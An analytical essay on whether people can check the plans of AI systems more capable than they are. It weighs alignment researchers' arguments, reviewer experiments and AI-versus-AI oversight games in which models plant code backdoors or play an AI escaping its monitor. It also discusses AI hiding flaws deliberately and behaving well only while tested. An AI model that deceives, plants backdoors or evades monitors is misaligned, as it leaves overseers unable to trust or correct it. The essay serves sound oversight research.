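Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the pessimistic case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than people in the field where they use it considers options they would not think of. Its plans act on a world that people only partly understand, and the plans are useful because the system knows something people don't. Yudkowsky concludes that people can't tell from such a system's output whether the results will be good.

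In one of Yudkowsky's examples, thirteenth-century engineers are given a correct design for an air conditioner but can't see why cold air would come out, because they don't know the physics. They could build one and feel the air, but Yudkowsky is mainly worried about plans so powerful that the first failure would leave no chance to learn from it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that research into almost any object in the house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would usually turn up a defect well worth paying to avoid. He says buyers don't notice the defect, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it. His explanation for missing such defects is "I don't know what to pay attention to", and he expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same problem.

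The claim about household goods is an impression, and one commenter had the opposite impression, that looking into popular products mostly reveals good ideas the buyer had missed. But the experiments support Wentworth's mechanism. Without instructions, only one of 33 reviewers noticed that a program logged personal details, and the four-line folder check fooled people who didn't know that a step was missing.

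### The case that checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation" in most fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours for four people to review. Separate committees still agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers.

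The 77% agreement is only 14.5 percentage points above chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right. The experts who rated research proposals before anyone had tried them were poor at predicting which would work.

But Leike doesn't expect people to manage alone. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he conceded that people are bad at finding bugs but said it is much easier to judge whether a reported bug is real. People would therefore check the bugs that AI critics report.

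Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and wrote that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also doubts that anyone will have to approve a single decisive plan. He expects early powerful systems to learn on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, which would give people more chances to catch a mistake.

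*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) compared solving reasoning problems with grading solutions to them, using 195 people recruited online. Grading took significantly less time than solving. Participants solved 81% of the problems correctly, but when a solution reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, they graded it correctly only 75% of the time. When the fault was a missing step, they did little better than chance.

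#### Does a reviewer have to catch everything?

Wentworth gives a counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A commenter replied that a reviewer doesn't need such a method, because the reviewer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one.

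People could likewise refuse any plan they can't follow. Yudkowsky would answer that a plan whose effects people fully understand comes from a system weaker than they are in that field, so they would be refusing the plans they needed AI for. How much they would lose is an empirical question. In Kirchner's experiment, solutions that people could check were somewhat less accurate, but the experiment used only school mathematics problems.

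In the same discussion, one commenter said reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. Another replied that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result. Both can be right. A reviewer who catches 20% of flawed plans, independently each time, has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten flawed plans. That may be enough to expose an unreliable planner if people can repair its mistakes. But if a single flawed plan would have irreversible effects, the reviewer still has only a 20% chance of catching it.

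Leike concedes that evaluation may be much harder when an AI hides flaws on purpose. If reviewers don't dare run a program because it might be malicious, rewriting it could be easier than finding the malicious code. In most of the experiments on human reviewers, the flaws were either mistakes or planted by researchers, rather than hidden by a capable system that chose where to put them.

### The view that present evidence says little

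By January 2026, Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic, but he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. Overseeing models whose output people can't understand remained unsolved. Leike's plan is to first build an AI researcher of about human ability, whose work people can check, and then have it work on that problem.

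Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, is more sceptical. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Herd says the good behaviour of today's assistants is "very little evidence" about much more capable systems working independently. Herd is talking about AI behaviour, but one could say the same about reviewers' performance in these experiments, since nearly all the flaws were ones a competent person could understand once someone pointed them out.

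A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* objects that fairly capable and well-behaved models already exist and can monitor their successors. That may work, but it depends on how well AI systems review one another, which experiments on people can't measure.

If people overlook a wrong comparison sign in a short function, there is little reason to expect them to do better on a long plan in a field they don't understand. If they had caught every such mistake, we would have learned much less about how well they would review the plan.

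### Four changes that a stronger planner brings

A stronger planner will probably make fewer mistakes. When researchers varied how often targets appeared in visual search, people missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare. Studies of radiologists have found a similar pattern. Experiments on AI output usually fixed the share of flawed items. In Shaw and Nave's experiments the share varied by chance, but about half of the answers were wrong, so they didn't test flaws as rare as one in a thousand.

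The flaws that remain may also be subtler. The evidence on subtlety is better, and most of it is discouraging. In the holiday experiment, swapping one flaw for another cut the detection rate by about two thirds. Wen and colleagues came closer to varying the producer by comparing the same model's wrong answers before and after training on approval. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) also raises the concern that AI systems may make "alien mistakes", unlike those people make. Reviewers learn what to look for largely from human mistakes, so their experience might not help them catch these.

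Third, reviewers may be unable to follow the reasons for a plan. Kirchner's judges did worse as the solutions became less readable, but they had only 45 seconds for each one, and they were capable of understanding the mathematics. The chess games came closer to a real gap in understanding, but there were only two, and most of the advisers were lying. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is "wildly overconfident" that advanced AI will think in alien ways, since it may learn much of its reasoning from people and do science in a recognisable way. If so, reviewers might be able to follow arguments they couldn't have produced.

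Finally, the technology behind a stronger planner can provide better tools for reviewers. Several experiments compared people with and without such help, and critiques helped reviewers find more of the planted flaws in summaries. Khan and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, though the judges were choosing between two answers, one of which was right. Reviewers may also get worse while the tools improve. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which relying on AI weakens people's judgement and their poorer oversight then affects training.

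These changes will arrive together, so a change in the miss rate at work won't show which of them caused it.

### How worse detection can mean fewer accidents

Suppose a planner submits 10,000 plans, 10% of them flawed, and reviewers miss 60% of the flawed ones. Suppose its successor makes far fewer mistakes, but reviewers miss 95% of its flawed plans because they check less carefully and the remaining flaws are subtle. Both miss rates are invented for illustration.

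| | Weaker planner | Stronger planner |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share missed | 60% | 95% |
| Flawed plans stopped | 400 | 0.5 |
| Flawed plans approved | 600 | 9.5 |

People are much worse at catching the stronger planner's flaws, but they approve about 1/63 as many flawed plans. If every flaw does the same harm, the stronger planner is much safer. The advantage disappears if each of its flaws does about 63 times as much harm, which is possible if people give it more important work. It also disappears if people approve 63 times as many plans because plans have become easier to produce.

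The comparison also changes if the stronger planner's flaws are systematic. People might be able to repair the problems caused by 600 unrelated mistakes one at a time, but nine plans that all weaken the same safeguard could fail together, and each might look acceptable to someone reviewing it alone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a related danger in judging whether an AI system is safe. Even if every piece of evidence is correct, the overall assessment can be badly wrong if it is based on a wrong estimate of how those pieces are correlated.

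A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, replies that people already give less weight to work from sources they trust less. That helps if they know roughly how much to discount the work, but with the stronger planner they might not. Reviewers stop an average of 0.5 flawed plans per 10,000 plans. They would stop just as many if 1% of plans were flawed and they missed 99.5% of those, but 99.5 flawed plans would then get through. Reviewers therefore can't use the number of flawed plans they catch to tell which case they are in.

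So the stronger planner's safety comes almost entirely from the planner itself. Human approval adds very little, and it may block many sound plans. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of sound plans, they turn away about 200 of them for every flawed plan they stop.

### Oversight games between AI models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. **Every overseer in the experiments was an AI model.** The models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini".

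- In Mafia, five Guards talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard picks a winner.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes its tests but fails on one chosen input, and the Guard says whether the code contains a backdoor.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

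The researchers rated each model's skill in both roles with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(H − G) ÷ 400</sup>)

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard's chance is about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena. They expected ratings to stay flat while a model is too weak to play properly, then rise in a straight line, then level off once extra ability no longer helps. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they kept only as many of these three parts as the data justified.

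In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, but more capable Houdinis did not. In Mafia, both roles improved with ability, and Guards improved faster. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster because the stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to catch, so a more capable system doesn't necessarily produce subtler flaws, at least among these models.

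#### Climbing the gap in steps

In nested oversight, a weak overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks the next one up, and so on. This might work better than checking the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. If Guards and Houdinis of the same general ability are equally matched, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time.

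If the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis, the single step succeeds 50% of the time. Each of the two smaller steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Splitting the gap can therefore help, but only if the game already favours the overseer.

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate the chance of success at a 400-point gap in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

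| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The success rates fall further as the gap between planner and reviewer widens.

All of these percentages come from extending the lines beyond the data. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. In the backdoor games that the researchers ran, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half of the time against the weakest Guards. The games were also simple, and the researchers prompted the models to deceive.

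The results can't give a miss rate for people either. People don't have a Chatbot Arena score that measures their ability as overseers, and they get tired, take shortcuts and know things that models don't. Engels and colleagues note that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person. The slopes differed a lot between games, which is useful for human review because it suggests that how quickly oversight fails may depend on the task as much as on the size of the gap in ability.

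### Relying on a result that nobody reads

Mathematicians can accept an AI's work even when it is too long for anyone to review. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

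A team of four inspecting code at the speeds Fagan recommended would need about a million person-hours to go through 17 million lines, or some 500 years of full-time work for one person. With Lean, a program checks the proof, so people only need to trust that program and make sure that the formal statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis. If it is, a subtle flaw in the proof won't be missed because a reviewer was tired.

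This works because mathematics has a formal standard of correctness, which most plans lack. A commenter on Wentworth's post about Christiano gave the example of choosing a refrigerator. Nobody can write a formula that is true only of the refrigerator that best serves the buyer's long-term values. If an AI gave a proof that it had found the best one, the buyer couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values.

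Another commenter suggested asking AI for a proof along with its work, and someone compared this to davidad's research. A proof about a plan would have to rest on a description of the world, so it wouldn't cover facts missing from that description. In the Waypoint interviews, one plan failed because of a network restriction it had left out, and a proof based on the same incomplete description would have missed the restriction too.

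Computers can still check parts of many plans against a formal standard, such as whether a budget adds up or whether an agent never gets access to a payment system, leaving people more time to review the rest. Anthropic similarly considers automated research comparatively safe when results are scored on an objective benchmark instead of judged by fallible people. But a benchmark gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof. The model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two easy tests learned to write wrong programs that also passed people's tests.

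### An experiment that could tell the positions apart

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without warning them, to see whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, they are unlikely to catch harder ones. Catching the flaws would be less informative, because it wouldn't show how much more capable than the researchers a model could be before they failed to notice its flaws.

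A stronger test would vary the skill gap between planner and reviewer. It would need a field where researchers can measure skill and see how plans turn out, such as chess or running a simulated computer network.

1. Planners of several strengths write plans for the same tasks. Nobody plants flaws or tells the planners to deceive.
2. Reviewers of several skill levels approve or reject the plans. Some work alone, and others have AI critics as strong as the planner.
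3. The researchers carry out every plan, including the rejected ones, and record the results. They run each plan several times, because a good plan can fail through bad luck.
4. For each pairing of reviewer and planner, they calculate d′, so that general suspicion doesn't count as skill.

To separate the four changes, the researchers would first give every reviewer the same share of flawed plans, then lower that share for some of them. They could also compare plans with and without the planner's reasons, and check whether reviewers could follow those reasons.

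If Yudkowsky and Wentworth are right, d′ should fall towards zero as the gap between planner and reviewer widens, even with critics. Leike and Christiano's argument predicts that reviewers with critics will keep most of their ability to tell good plans from bad ones. A more direct test of that argument would be to show reviewers either a real flaw or an invented one, each with a persuasive explanation, and have them say which it was. A commenter on Wentworth's post about verification suggested looking for flaws that take people an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise. If the time needed to recognise a flaw rises steeply with the planner's ability, having critics search for flaws won't be enough.

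Researchers could also test the view that present experiments reveal little about much stronger planners. They could use results from the smaller gaps between planner and reviewer to predict d′ at the largest gap before looking at the results there. If the prediction is badly wrong, they should distrust extrapolation to still stronger planners. If it is accurate, extrapolation becomes more credible, though it could still fail at larger gaps.

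If the experiment relied on naturally occurring flaws, it would need a very large number of plans. To distinguish a detection rate of 40% from one of 20%, researchers need about 80 flawed plans in each group. If one plan in 1,000 is flawed, they would have to carry out around 80,000 plans to find 80. They could find flaws faster by using harder tasks, on which even the strongest planner often fails, but those mistakes may not resemble the planner's rare mistakes on ordinary work.

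Results can also be hard to trace to their causes. In a discussion of delegated work, one commenter imagined a product that works only if 100 people each make their part correctly. The product fails, and nobody can tell whose part was at fault. A simulation would help, because researchers could change one step of a failed plan and run it again. But even a simulation with thousands of plans wouldn't rule out Yudkowsky's worry that a planner might recognise the test and behave well until its plans had real consequences.
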